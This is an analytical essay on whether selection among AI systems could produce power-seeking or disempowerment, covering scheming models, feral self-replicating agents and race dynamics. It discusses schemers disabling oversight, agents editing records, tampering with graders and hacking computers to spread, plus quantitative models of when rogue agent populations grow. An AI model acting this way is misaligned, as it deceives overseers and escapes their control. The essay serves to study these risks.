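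Testing can miss rare failures. A system that fails in 3 of every 10,000 tasks has about a 5% chance of passing all of 10,000 random tests. If customers then give it a million similar tasks, it will fail about 300 times. Testing is even more likely to miss failures that occur in situations testers would not think to create.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry agrees that testing of this kind carries some risk, but says the same was true of all breeding until recently. Dog breeders judged dogs by their looks and behaviour and knew nothing about their genetics. This is a fair answer to the claim that opacity makes breeding impossible. It is a weaker answer to the worry about rare failures, because thousands of copies of an AI model can share a flaw and all face the same unfamiliar situation in the same week.

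The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, whether it evolved or emerged from training. Boudry thinks language models only appear to deceive. He says they learned from text by people who sometimes lie, so they produce lies where lies fit the story, just as they declare undying love in a romance. He argues that a biological deceiver has a stake in the outcome because successful deception leaves more copies of its genes, but a deployed language model has no stake because its future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone.

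That last claim seems too strong. If customers keep a flattering assistant and cancel an honest one, what the assistant says does affect how many copies its developer runs and what the next version is like. Boudry himself says that pressure from companies, regulators and consumers has made AI systems sycophantic. His point that developers retrain a model when they notice it deceiving people is more convincing. Müller and colleagues are also right that a successful lie has the same effect on its victim wherever the model learned to lie.

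Boudry expects self-preserving drives to take a very long time to evolve, but he mentions thousands of generations in one essay and millions in the other, and derives neither figure. The number of generations must depend on the trait. In Spiegelman's test tubes, a mutant that resisted a chemical could take over within an hour or so once it existed, whereas an animal's whole set of drives took vastly longer to evolve. An agent that spreads because it is slightly harder to delete might need only fast evolution like the mutant's.

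*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives a biological reason to think today's models lack such drives. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself or it dies, and natural selection has favoured organisms that reject a bad action before it kills them. An animal spits out a bitter berry because its ancestors did better when they avoided poisonous fruit. Large language models make things for others and take their goals from users' prompts, so on Heylighen's account they have no urge to survive or compete. This suggests that selection for usefulness would work against selfishness, because a model that put its own survival first would often serve its users worse. But his explanation implies that something like a survival drive could evolve in AI systems if their spread came to depend on protecting themselves.

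### Where the two sides agree

Müller and colleagues defend their call for immediate regulation with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm. He blames it for delaying Golden Rice, a crop modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency, and for leading countries to suspend the AstraZeneca vaccine during the COVID pandemic. But he grants that catastrophic risks may be an exception, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild.

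He grants a good deal more in his earlier essay. Some AI systems will probably go feral one day, he thinks, whether by accident or because someone releases them on purpose. They would then be hard to eliminate, because attempts to remove them would favour the ones that are best at evading removal. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems hunting the feral ones. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, he says, and he thinks only an AI system that improved itself extremely fast could win outright. (He notes one exception, the large animals that early humans hunted to extinction, but replies that feral AI systems would face other AI systems as well as people.)

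Müller and colleagues concede that evolvable AI may only be at an early stage. In *Evolvable AI* they had asked whether the world was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry answered that the COVID virus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, while AI systems have always been under human control. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant only that regulators could have acted on known dangers before the pandemic.

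Much of the remaining disagreement is empirical. Researchers could test whether more capable models are harder to control under the same safeguards, and whether the modified models that people copy most are better at getting past filters. They could also test whether self-copying agents pass on differences that affect how well their copies spread, and how quickly defenders remove them. Rana and Singh argue that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios will be little use to regulators until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

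### Humans and AI as a joint unit

In both breeding and ferality, people and AI systems remain separate populations. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggests that the two could instead merge into a single unit of selection. The complex cells of animals and plants arose in a similar way, when two free-living microbes joined, and their descendants now reproduce as one.

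Rainey explains how such mergers begin through "ecological scaffolding", in which outside conditions make a group reproduce as a unit before its members have evolved a way to do so themselves. He reports an experiment that Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell ran with red and green strains of a bacterium. They put an equal mixture into each of 60 small wells, so that every community looked yellow. Every two days they kept 30 communities and used each to start two new ones. When they chose the 30 at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to yellow, both strains survived, because selection among communities had overcome the green strain's advantage within them.

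For people and AI, the scaffold would be a set of social rules. Suppose everyone had to carry an AI device, and each child received one with algorithms copied from its parents' devices. Person-device pairs that left more children would then pass on both the genes and the algorithms. Rainey expects selection among these pairs to align the reproductive interests of people and devices and make them more and more dependent on each other, until the rules were no longer necessary. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, a Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology release on later work by Rainey and Michael Hochberg, says people might eventually supply reproduction and energy while AI handles information. It also warns of uncontrollable developments if AI begins to evolve by itself.

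Today's AI assistants lack the inheritance this proposal requires. A company typically updates its assistant for all its customers, so we shouldn't expect a child's version to resemble the parents' version more than a neighbour's. The process would also be slow. The bacteria went through 35 rounds in 70 days, while 35 human generations at 25 years each would take 875 years, and AI systems could change enormously within a single generation.

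Shared reproductive interests would give AI systems a reason to keep people alive and having children, but not necessarily to leave them in charge. Rainey himself worries that someone could manipulate such a transition for malevolent ends. If people became unable to live without their devices, they might be unable to reverse the arrangement, even though neither partner had gone feral or set out to dominate the other.

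## Whether selection removes the need for planning and strategic awareness

People who say that selection could put AI systems in control without planning may mean any of three things:

- Selection produces agents that plan to gain power. It explains where their goals came from, but the agents still plan.
- Selection spreads traits that gather resources or make a system hard to remove, although no AI system represents power or works towards it.
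- Firms and users plan, each for their own ends, and the harm is a result that none of them planned. The AI systems need not plan, but people do.

Hendrycks's argument contains all three, which is partly why it is hard to assess. To separate them, suppose a software company sells an agent that handles cancellation requests for television companies. The software company runs many variants of the agent, which differ in their prompts, notes and fine-tuning. Every week it checks how many customers each variant persuaded to stay, copies the best performers and retires the worst. If one variant in a hundred starts with a trait that leads to 10% more copies a week than the other variants get, most variants will have the trait after 49 weeks.

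That calculation is the same whether the trait is a friendly manner, a confusing cancellation procedure or a secret plan to take over the billing system. But attempts to remove these traits would have very different results.

### When selection produces planners

Suppose one variant wants to survive and works out that its survival depends on the weekly retention figure. It might serve customers well while people are watching and look for a way to edit the records when they are not. Selection would explain why agents like this became common, but their later actions would be the result of planning.

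*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how training could favour such agents before anyone sells them. Christiano uses the term "influence-seeking patterns" for anything that tends to expand its own influence, such as an organism or a company obsessed with growth. Such a pattern can come to dominate a large system unless something competes with it or suppresses it. Organisms can do this without planning, but his account of training does require planning. Training tries out a huge number of policies, or ways of turning inputs into actions, and keeps those that score well. A policy that seeks influence and understands its situation would score well in order to be deployed.

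Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would find influence-seeking policies. One reason for worry is that many goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the goal its developers intended is a much narrower target. But training changes a policy gradually, so the policy may already be doing roughly the right thing before it is clever enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. He still finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

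Counting possible goals is weak evidence, however, because training does not pick goals at random. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model first learns to simulate many different characters from text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If this is right, training mostly chooses among characters like those in the training text. Some of those characters are ambitious, but their proportion has little to do with how many goals are possible in principle.

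Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a more systematic way to think about this in 2025, which they called the behavioral selection model. They ask which patterns of thinking lead a model to act, during training, in ways that cause training to keep those patterns. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds:

- Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment, or something closely tied to it such as reward, for its own sake.
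- Schemers want influence because it would help them reach some other long-term goal.
- Kludges are bundles of habits that happened to score well in training, such as flattering users or writing code that only works on the test cases.

All three can behave identically in training, so developers can't tell from good scores which kind they have. In deployment, a schemer might disable oversight or try to shape the next model, while a kludge probably wouldn't carry out a strategy unlike anything in its training. The post also warns that its model leaves out an AI system's reflection on its own aims, which may matter more than selection.

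Training selects among habits within a single model by adjusting its weights, so nothing has to make copies. The weekly renewals select among whole deployed agents, including their prompts and notes, and depend on what customers do. Developers might train a model to stop obstructing customers, and the renewals could then favour a prompt that brings the obstruction back. The follow-up post predicts that motivations will keep changing after deployment, especially once agents have better memories and more ways to communicate.

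Only the third of Carlsmith's six premises needs rewriting to fit this version of the claim. It would become the claim that strategically aware planners that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do, because training and the market keep whatever performs well, including planners that behave well in order to gain influence. This change makes the premise easier to defend because it supplies a cause for the flawed objectives. It also somewhat supports the premise that people will be able to build strategically aware planners, because selection for performance might produce them even if nobody set out to. But anyone defending the argument must also explain why selection would not remove the power-seekers, since Carlsmith expects training to select strongly against any power-seeking that people can observe.

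Carlsmith's report contains much of this reasoning, under the heading "problems with search". He describes an experiment by Ackley and Littman in which simulated creatures evolved in a world where trees hid them from predators. The creatures became so attached to trees that, once past reproductive age, they starved rather than leave them. Selection had given them a goal that had correlated with success, and they pursued it even when it no longer helped. Such selection supports the power-seeking argument, but it does not remove the need for planning or strategic awareness.

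The appeal to selection adds a weakness that Carlsmith's original argument lacks. Heylighen thinks today's models have no evolved urge to compete, and adds that human-like reasoning does not imply a human-like desire for power. This is a good objection to the claim that selection will produce ambitious AI systems. It has less force against Carlsmith's argument, which rests on how useful power is to a planner, regardless of how the planner came about.

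### When traits spread without planning

One variant of the cancellation agent might keep customers because its answers are long and the cancellation link comes last. Another might store customer histories in a format that other software reads badly, which makes it expensive to replace. Neither variant needs a model of the company or a preference about its own survival. The engineers might not know why these variants do well.

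This version drops both planning and strategic awareness, and most of Carlsmith's premises have to change:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that control important resources and pass on traits affecting their own spread.
2. People will have strong incentives to deploy these systems and copy the successful ones.
3. It will be much harder to build populations in which no harmful, resource-gathering trait can spread than to build ones that look attractive to deploy.
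4. Some of these traits will spread and do enormous damage.
5. They will go on spreading faster than people can remove them, until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered.
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

The first three premises become easier to defend because they no longer depend on the systems' inner workings. The first is still a strong claim, since many programs could inherit useful traits without controlling anything important. An AI system could also do damage without seeking power. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a system manages an electricity grid for two towns, and a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only one of them during certain storms. This could hurt many people, but the system does not try to gain computing power or to stop engineers from fixing it.

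The last premise may also become slightly easier to defend. Carlsmith considers the hope that AI systems with their own objectives might create a good future even after people lost power, but there is less reason for that hope if the systems have no objectives for the future.

The fifth premise is much harder to defend without planning, which had explained how AI systems could overcome human correction. Suppose a regulator orders television companies to put a one-click cancellation button in every chat. A planner could see the rule coming and prepare for it, perhaps by persuading managers that the button was a security risk. Among variants that do not plan, selection could favour a way round the rule only after it took effect, and only if some variant already had one or soon acquired one.

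This difference matters most when people can remove every copy at once. A planner might have hidden a backup beforehand, but selection cannot act on a population with no survivors. Incomplete removal is more dangerous. Suppose a clean-up deletes all but ten of 10 million copies, and the survivors double every day. After 20 days, there will be over 10 million again. The same clean-up will work just as well the second time if the ten survived by luck, but it may remove hardly any copies if they survived because of a trait they pass on.

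Carlsmith tries to state the case for expecting power-seeking without mentioning agency. If a system brings about some kind of outcome in a wide range of circumstances, and power would promote that outcome in a new circumstance, then perhaps we should expect the system to seek power there too. But he notes that much depends on whether the behaviour would carry over. There is little reason to expect that of a kludge. For example, the variant with the badly placed link has no tendency to find another way to keep customers once the one-click button arrives.

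Something else must therefore prevent correction. The copies might spread too fast, people might depend on them too heavily to remove them, or people might lose the means to respond. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models one way people could lose those means, without assuming that AI systems reason about people or choose to cooperate. In the model, some AI systems spend part of their resources helping people, while others spend everything on copying themselves. People can restore systems after a failure, and they may favour the ones that helped them. As the human population shrinks, it can restore fewer systems, so AI lineages gain less by being helpful, and this can speed up the human decline.

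The model shows that disempowerment does not logically require a planner. If AI systems can grow without people restoring them, the human population can fall to zero. If they cannot restore themselves, human decline weakens them too, and under the model's assumptions they cannot drive people to extinction. But Lo and Zhao assume that systems which spend everything on copying harm people, and that this harm grows as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. Defending premise 5 would require showing that real systems behave this way and can grow without people's help. The cancellation agent is far from meeting either condition, since it runs on rented computers and disappears when the company stops paying.

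Christiano describes a sudden collapse that also requires little planning at first. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack disrupts a few automated systems, their failures disrupt others, and more and more systems face situations unlike any in their training. People may be unable to recover if they depend on those systems for essentials. But his account of the aftermath does involve planning. He thinks the main difference from an ordinary disaster is that people would face influence-seeking systems too sophisticated to remove. Without such systems, a cascade of failures might be terrible, but people could rebuild.

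### When only people plan

The television companies' managers may know that the agent makes it hard to cancel. They pay for it because it raises revenue, and the software company improves it because they pay. Customers stay subscribed to services they do not want, and the companies dismiss the call-centre workers who used to help them leave. Nobody planned for people to lose the ability to cancel services, and the agent could be little more than a script.

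The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the large-scale version of this "passive loss of control", in which people hand important decisions to AI systems whose workings are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. In "active loss of control", AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) similarly separates misalignment risks from systemic risks, which can arise without any single AI system behaving badly.

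Christiano argues that trial and error works best for goals that people can measure easily over short periods. A police force can reduce reported crime either by preventing crime or by discouraging reports. A company can measure profit more easily than it can measure whether customers are better off. He expects machine learning to widen the gap between what people can measure and what they want, because it can try so many strategies. He thinks people will notice the problems at first and improve the measures. Eventually, he predicts, that work will become too complex for human reasoning, and people will hand it over to trial and error as well.

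Carlsmith's argument can be rewritten around these human choices:

1. It will become possible and affordable for AI systems to do much of the work that gives people power, whether or not the systems plan.
2. Firms, governments and users will have strong incentives to hand this work over.
3. It will be much harder to reward AI systems for what people really want than for measurable substitutes that look good enough.
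4. Pursuing these substitutes will do enormous damage that nobody intended.
5. People will come to depend on the arrangement so heavily that nearly all of them permanently lose the power to change it.
6. This loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The premises about incentives and measurement are easier to defend than Carlsmith's originals because they describe familiar behaviour by firms and governments. The premise about correction also gains support, because people who profit from the agent will provide the resistance that unplanned spread lacks, even if the agent itself does not resist. If a regulator requires the one-click button, for example, television companies can hire lawyers, lobby against the rule or move the button somewhere inconvenient.

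But those people make permanent disempowerment harder to explain. If shareholders and managers still control the companies, some of humanity keeps its power, and the outcome looks more like oligarchy than AI dominance. Customers might also vote for stricter laws. The conclusion follows only if even the people at the top lose control, as they eventually do in Critch's production web. Christiano imagines investors surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking that their money is having an effect. Trial and error could happen to reward methods that manipulate investors this way, but the better the manipulation adapts to investors' checks, the more it looks like planning.

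In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Christiano compared mass delegation to hiring 100 billion employees who together become much more powerful than humans. He said people could not undo this, partly because they would have no alternative and partly because the new workforce could stop them. Having no alternative would be a problem even if the workforce consisted of simple tools, but a workforce that stops people from replacing it is much closer to Carlsmith's original worry.

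This version also depends less on selection among AI systems. If every television company used the same unchanging agent, there would be no variants to select among, but customers could still be unable to cancel. Competition would be selecting among companies and their methods. Evidence that markets reward harmful uses of AI therefore does not show that AI systems are evolving harmful traits.

### Whether defenders who plan would win

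A natural objection to the idea that harmful agents could become dominant without planning is that people can plan how to stop them. Engineers can study a harmful variant, work out why it spreads and block several other ways it could spread before any copy has found them. Carlsmith expects serious incidents to prompt recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, and he notes that accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. If people can often contain harm from systems that scheme, they should find it easier to contain harm from systems that cannot plan around their efforts.

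Christiano's argument that efforts to suppress influence-seeking could fail applies mainly to AI systems that plan. He compares these efforts to an immune system, and says they work only while the defender understands more than the system it is trying to suppress. If AI systems became more sophisticated than people, the defences would have to use AI too, and influence-seeking could arise within them. A system that does not plan cannot outthink its overseers, so people should keep their advantage over it as long as they pay attention.

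Understanding a problem is not enough to solve it, though. Carlsmith notes that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to reach a consensus on climate change by the 1980s, yet emissions remained a problem decades later. He uses the example to show that warnings about power-seeking AI might not be enough. It applies at least as well to harm without a hostile planner, since climate change has none. People failed to act because many of them benefited from the activities that caused the emissions.

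The climate example therefore supports the version in which people plan more than it supports the claim that unplanned traits could defeat a determined and united defence. Supporting that claim requires cases in which something without foresight kept spreading although people tried hard to stop it, and cancers and computer worms are the obvious candidates. Even a worm that nobody could eradicate would establish only part of premise 5, because it could persist for decades without taking control of anything.

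### Whether language-model agents already plan

A critic might say it doesn't matter whether selection could lead to harmful dominance without planning, because AI agents already plan. Coding agents break a task into steps, try them and revise their approach when something fails. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. Blind copying would be a strange explanation for all this behavior.

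Older evidence was less clear. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated agency "weakly plausible" and situational awareness "weakly implausible". These labels describe the strength and direction of the evidence, not probabilities, and the rating for situational awareness could change with more generous scoring. Situational awareness, which includes a system's knowledge of itself, also differs slightly from Carlsmith's strategic awareness. The review is a poor guide to the agents of late 2026, but its differing ratings illustrate that finding one of these properties does not establish the other.

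An agent can also plan its work without planning its own spread. The cancellation agent may carefully work out which discount to offer each customer and never consider the weekly renewal. If it stores records in a format that makes it expensive to replace, that trait can spread even though it plays no part in the agent's plans. Many useful agents might plan their work well without strategic awareness.

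A developer who searched the agents' plans for signs of a power grab would find nothing wrong with the agent that is expensive to replace. To detect harm that builds up in this way, the developer would have to track which traits spread as agents are copied, and why. Uuk and colleagues exclude passive loss of control from their review, so its conclusions have little bearing on such harm.

Still, an ability to plan could make selection more dangerous, even among agents with no interest in power. If the regulator required a one-click cancellation button, an agent told to raise retention might invent a way round it within minutes, such as warning customers that they would lose their saved programmes. Without planning, such a tactic would have to arise by chance. The agent would only be trying to meet a sales target, but if the tactic worked, the company would make more copies of it.

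## Mathematical models of selection and population growth

In the example of the cancellation agent, a trait that started in 1% of the variants and gave them 10% more copies a week reached half of them after about 48 weeks. Its odds started at 1 to 99 and grew by a factor of 1.1 each week. With a 1% advantage, the trait would take about 460 weeks to reach half, and with a 20% advantage, about 25.

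If each generation lasted a year instead of a week, the trait with a 10% advantage would need 48 years. A small advantage therefore matters much more among prompts and notes, which can change daily, than among model versions that a developer releases once or twice a year.

This arithmetic falls well short of the model Cowen wanted from Hendrycks. It assumes the 10% advantage and leaves out developers who notice the trait and remove it.

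### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price published an equation in the early 1970s that separates the effect of selection from everything else that changes a population. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, writes it like this:

Δz̄ = Σ(Δqᵢ)zᵢ + Σq′ᵢ(Δzᵢ)

Here z is 1 for an agent that has the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, so the average, z̄, is the share of agents with the trait. The share of parents of type i is qᵢ, and q′ᵢ is the share of offspring that descend from those parents, whether or not the offspring still have the trait. Δ is the change from parents to offspring.

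The first sum is the selection term, the change that comes from some parents leaving more offspring than others. The second is the transmission term, which covers all change that comes from offspring differing from their own parents, for example because of copying errors or retraining. An offspring can also have several parents, each assigned a fraction of it, which is convenient for AI because developers sometimes merge models.

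Suppose 10 agents in a population of 100 carry a trait with a fitness of 1.5, and the other 90 have a fitness of 1.0. The carriers leave 15 offspring and the others leave 90, so the trait's share rises from 10% to 15 out of 105, or 14.3%. The selection term is 4.3 percentage points and the transmission term is zero.

If developers retrain 40% of the carriers' offspring to remove the trait, six of the 15 lose it, leaving nine carriers among 105 agents, or 8.6%. The selection term is still 4.3 points, but the transmission term is now minus 5.7 points, so the trait becomes rarer even though carriers leave more offspring on average than other agents.

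The trait stops spreading when the two terms cancel. In this example that takes a correction rate of 30%, because 70% of 15 is 10.5, which is exactly a tenth of 105. For a trait with fitness w and share q, where everyone else has a fitness of 1, the break-even rate is:

(1 − q)(1 − 1/w)

If carriers of a trait have a fitness of 1.5 relative to non-carriers, developers would have to correct one third of the carriers' offspring to stop the trait from spreading when it is very rare. The required rate falls as the trait becomes common, because carriers then compete mostly with each other. Developers who always corrected 20% of the carriers' offspring would therefore stop the trait from spreading beyond 40% of the population, but would not eliminate it. To eliminate it, they would have to correct more than a third.

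Hendrycks and Boudry disagree largely about the size of these two terms. Hendrycks argues that competition favors selfish traits, which makes the selection term positive. Boudry's breeders can respond by retiring agents with the trait, which lowers its fitness, or by retraining them, which makes the transmission term more negative. But transmission can also help a harmful trait. If 2% of the other agents' offspring pick it up from shared notes, they add 1.8 carriers to the nine that escaped correction. This brings the trait's share to 10.3%, so it is spreading again despite a 40% correction rate.

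Critics such as Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield call the Price equation a mathematical tautology and warn that it can fool people into thinking they have built a model. Frank replies that he used the same phrase himself, meaning that the equation expresses total change in another form, and that such forms are useful when they reveal hidden relationships. He grants that the equation alone doesn't contain enough information to follow a population through many generations. The result that a trait would settle at 40% depends on the extra assumption that its fitness and the correction rate never change. Applying the result to real AI systems would require justifying that assumption.

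### The reproduction number

A trait can take over a population that is dying out. Suppose ordinary agents leave 0.80 copies each per generation on average, and agents with the trait leave 0.88. Agents with the trait have the same 10% advantage as before, but if they start as 100 out of 10,000, they will probably all be gone by the 48th generation.

Whether the number of agents grows depends on the reproduction number, which is the average number of new working copies each copy produces before it is removed. If a copy sets up another every ten days and lasts 20 days on average, the reproduction number is two. If defenders learn to remove copies after eight days, it falls to 0.8 and the population eventually dies out. A shrinking population can still do harm, since 1,000 copies with a reproduction number of 0.8 would produce about 4,000 more before dying out.

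Selection can also raise the reproduction number of a whole population. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 copies have a reproduction number of 0.9, and the other ten have a trait that raises it to 1.1. The total falls below 200 after about 20 generations as the ordinary copies disappear, and defenders who watched only the total would think they were winning. But the copies with the trait multiply throughout, and by the 50th generation there are nearly 1,200 copies, almost all with the trait.

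### When agents help each other spread

The reproduction number may also depend on how many agents there are. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a population of agents that hack into computers or steal access to AI services in order to run more agents. The new agents can be copies, open-weight models running on stolen computers, or agents already running elsewhere that the population recruits. The model counts only active systems that can help add others, which excludes a stolen file of weights that nobody runs. A controller and its internal helpers count as one agent when they act as one system.

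In the simplest version, each agent works alone. It makes one attempt per time step and succeeds with probability p. Each success adds κ agents on average, and in the same time the population loses a fraction μ of its members because defenders shut them down or they run out of resources. The population grows only if:

p > μ/κ

If each success adds one agent and a fifth of the agents disappear per step, the population grows only if agents succeed more than 20% of the time. In general, it grows when the reproduction number κp/μ, the ratio of gains to losses, exceeds one. Here κ is the number of agents added per success, p is the probability of success per step, and μ is the fraction of agents lost per step. The starting number of agents doesn't change this threshold, because gains and losses are both proportional to the population.

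Collaboration changes this. Suppose all the agents work on one joint attempt, share what they discover, and can each add κ agents if it succeeds. A larger group can explore more ways of breaking in, so its chance of success rises with its size. Crawley and Tanaka assume that each doubling of the group multiplies the remaining chance of failure by the same amount, 2 to the power of −β, where β measures how much collaboration helps. If a group of N₀ agents succeeds with probability p₀, the population breaks even at this size:

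N = N₀ × [(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In the paper's numerical example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time but needs 20% to break even. With β at 0.035, each doubling of group size cuts the chance of failure by only about 2.4%, so the group needs about 463 agents to reach the threshold. Smaller groups shrink and larger ones grow, even though the individual agents are equally capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who reported with Edith Bowen in 1932 that goldfish survive longer in a group than alone. A laboratory that tested only 16 agents would see the population shrink and might wrongly conclude that larger groups were also safe.

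The formula assumes that κ stays constant, so the agents never run short of computers to break into or accounts to steal. It also assumes that defenders remove the same fraction of agents however many there are. The threshold is very sensitive to both assumptions. If a shortage of computers cut κ by a third, or if defenders removed 50% more agents, the break-even probability would rise from 20% to 30% and the threshold from 463 agents to about 21,000. A large population would probably be easier to notice, which would increase losses, though it might also overwhelm the people trying to remove it. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that κ and μ could vary with population size.

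A shortage of computing power could also change which agents spread. The theoretical biologist Alex Washburne points to the ecologist David Tilman's rule that when species compete for the same limited resource, the winner is the one that can keep reproducing at the lowest level of that resource. By this rule, a shortage would favour agents that run on cheap hardware, even if more capable agents had spread faster while computers were plentiful.

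Collaboration may stop helping as a group grows. In one variation, Crawley and Tanaka add a bottleneck, such as a shared communication channel, that limits how much useful work a group can do. The threshold rises to about 550 agents, and if β is below about 0.026, no group of any size can grow. In another variation, agents in large groups interfere with each other so much that the group's total work declines. Only populations between about 760 and 2,610 agents then grow, so growth eventually stops even if defenders do nothing.

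Joint attempts pose a further difficulty because they succeed or fail for the whole group. Suppose each success adds one agent per member and a fifth of the members disappear per step. A group of 1,000 succeeds about 22% of the time, so on average it gains 221 agents per step and loses 200. But a fairly typical run of one success and four failures would leave only about 740 agents. A few lucky groups raise the average while most groups shrink. With these numbers, a group would need roughly 7,800 members to grow in a typical run, although this threshold is closer to the one for average growth when gains and losses per step are smaller.

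The model also keeps the mix of agents fixed as the population changes size, so it describes growth without evolution. It represents each joint attempt as a search through many possible sequences of actions, which is close to planning. The condition for agents that work alone doesn't require such a search, and it would apply equally well to a computer worm that follows a fixed script. The collaborative version is therefore better evidence about capable hackers than about systems that spread without planning.

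### Races between developers

The intensity of competition between developers may affect how often they correct harmful traits and how closely they watch their agents. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between zero and one. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with a probability of one minus its safety level.

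A team that gives up a little safety becomes more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. How much it gives up depends on what the model calls enmity. At an enmity of zero a team does not care who wins, while at one it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where none of them can do better by changing only its own choice. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster is:

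1 − m/(en)

Here m is the maximum capability, e is the enmity and n is the number of teams. If m ≥ en, the probability is zero.

With a maximum capability of two and an enmity of one, two teams take every precaution, but five teams have a 60% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity among the five reduces the chance to 20%. Information makes the race more dangerous. If each of two teams knows its own capability, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 33%, and if both also know each other's, it rises to 42%. A leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, except in some cases where each team knows only its own capability. In those cases only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

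Armstrong and his co-authors assume that teams work out their best choices, whereas Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, assume that developers tend to copy whoever is doing better. Their model therefore describes selection among ways of developing AI. Pairs of developers race over many rounds for a large final prize. Safe developers spend resources on precautions and move at speed 1, while unsafe developers skip the precautions and move at a higher speed, s. An unsafe developer loses all its winnings with probability r. Some developers start out safe and then copy their rival's previous move.

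If the race is short and the final prize is much larger than the income from each round, unsafe conduct spreads when:

r < 1 − 1/(3s)

But developers as a group would earn more if everyone were safe whenever:

r > 1 − 1/s

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, both conditions hold for risks between about 33% and 78%. For example, suppose the risk is 60% and one unit is what a safe developer expects from the final prize, per round, when racing another safe developer. Two unsafe developers racing each other expect only 0.6 each, because their speed does not make up for the risk. An unsafe developer racing a safe one expects 1.2, because it takes the whole prize if it avoids a setback, while the safe one gets nothing. A developer equally likely to meet either kind of rival therefore expects 0.9 by being unsafe and 0.5 by being safe. Developers who copy more successful ones become unsafe,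 and all of them then do worse than if they had stayed safe.

When the risk of disaster is below 33%, unsafe conduct spreads and is profitable, but this result counts only the developers' earnings. If a disaster also harmed the public, unsafe conduct could be bad for society at much lower risks, and it would still spread because the developers would not bear the public's losses.

Longer races favour caution because the income from each round matters more than the final prize, and in this model a developer caught acting unsafely loses that round's income. Han and colleagues find that under some conditions in a long race, safe conduct spreads even though developers would earn more on average by taking risks. They conclude that regulators need to know roughly how long a race will last before they intervene. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*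 (2022), which presents later results from this research, reports that punishing all unsafe conduct can discourage useful innovation, and that punishing it only in developers who have voluntarily committed to safety can avoid this problem.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. Their main analysis covered 338 participants playing in pairs. In each round, they chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but increased their risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

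The researchers had predicted that people would act more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between 60% and 90%. People's attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. In unplanned analyses, participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their rival had done so, which fits the idea that unsafe conduct spreads through competition. The evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just acted safely, those further ahead were less likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for first-round choices.

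*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that existing models focus largely on winner-takes-all races. Real competition may not work this way. AI companies can also share safety tests or agree in advance to share extraordinary profits. Either would weaken the incentive to cut corners on safety.

The race models describe how developers behave, so they do not show that selfish traits spread among AI systems. But unsafe development could indirectly help such traits spread. In the example with a fitness of 1.5, a developer who corrected 40% of the carriers' offspring would eventually eliminate the trait. If competition led the developer to correct only 20%, the trait would spread to 40% of the agents, with its fitness unchanged.

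### Which inputs researchers have measured

Researchers have measured how often some agents set up working copies of themselves in controlled tests, which gives partial evidence about p. There is much less evidence about how collaboration affects it. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their curve to published scores for groups of one, four and 16 agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of exploiting known software flaws, β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on the agents' reasoning effort. In the numerical case above, the lower value would put the threshold at about 1,800 agents and the higher value at about 90. Many other curves would also fit scores from only three group sizes, and the test did not require agents to set up more agents. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem.

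Crawley and Tanaka chose the ratio of μ to κ for illustration. To estimate μ, researchers would need to know how long unauthorised agents last before someone stops them. They could start with how quickly companies that rent out computers shut down hijacked accounts, which those companies may already know. To estimate κ, they would need to know how many more agents a successful break-in can support, which depends on the size of the model and the computers the break-in reaches.

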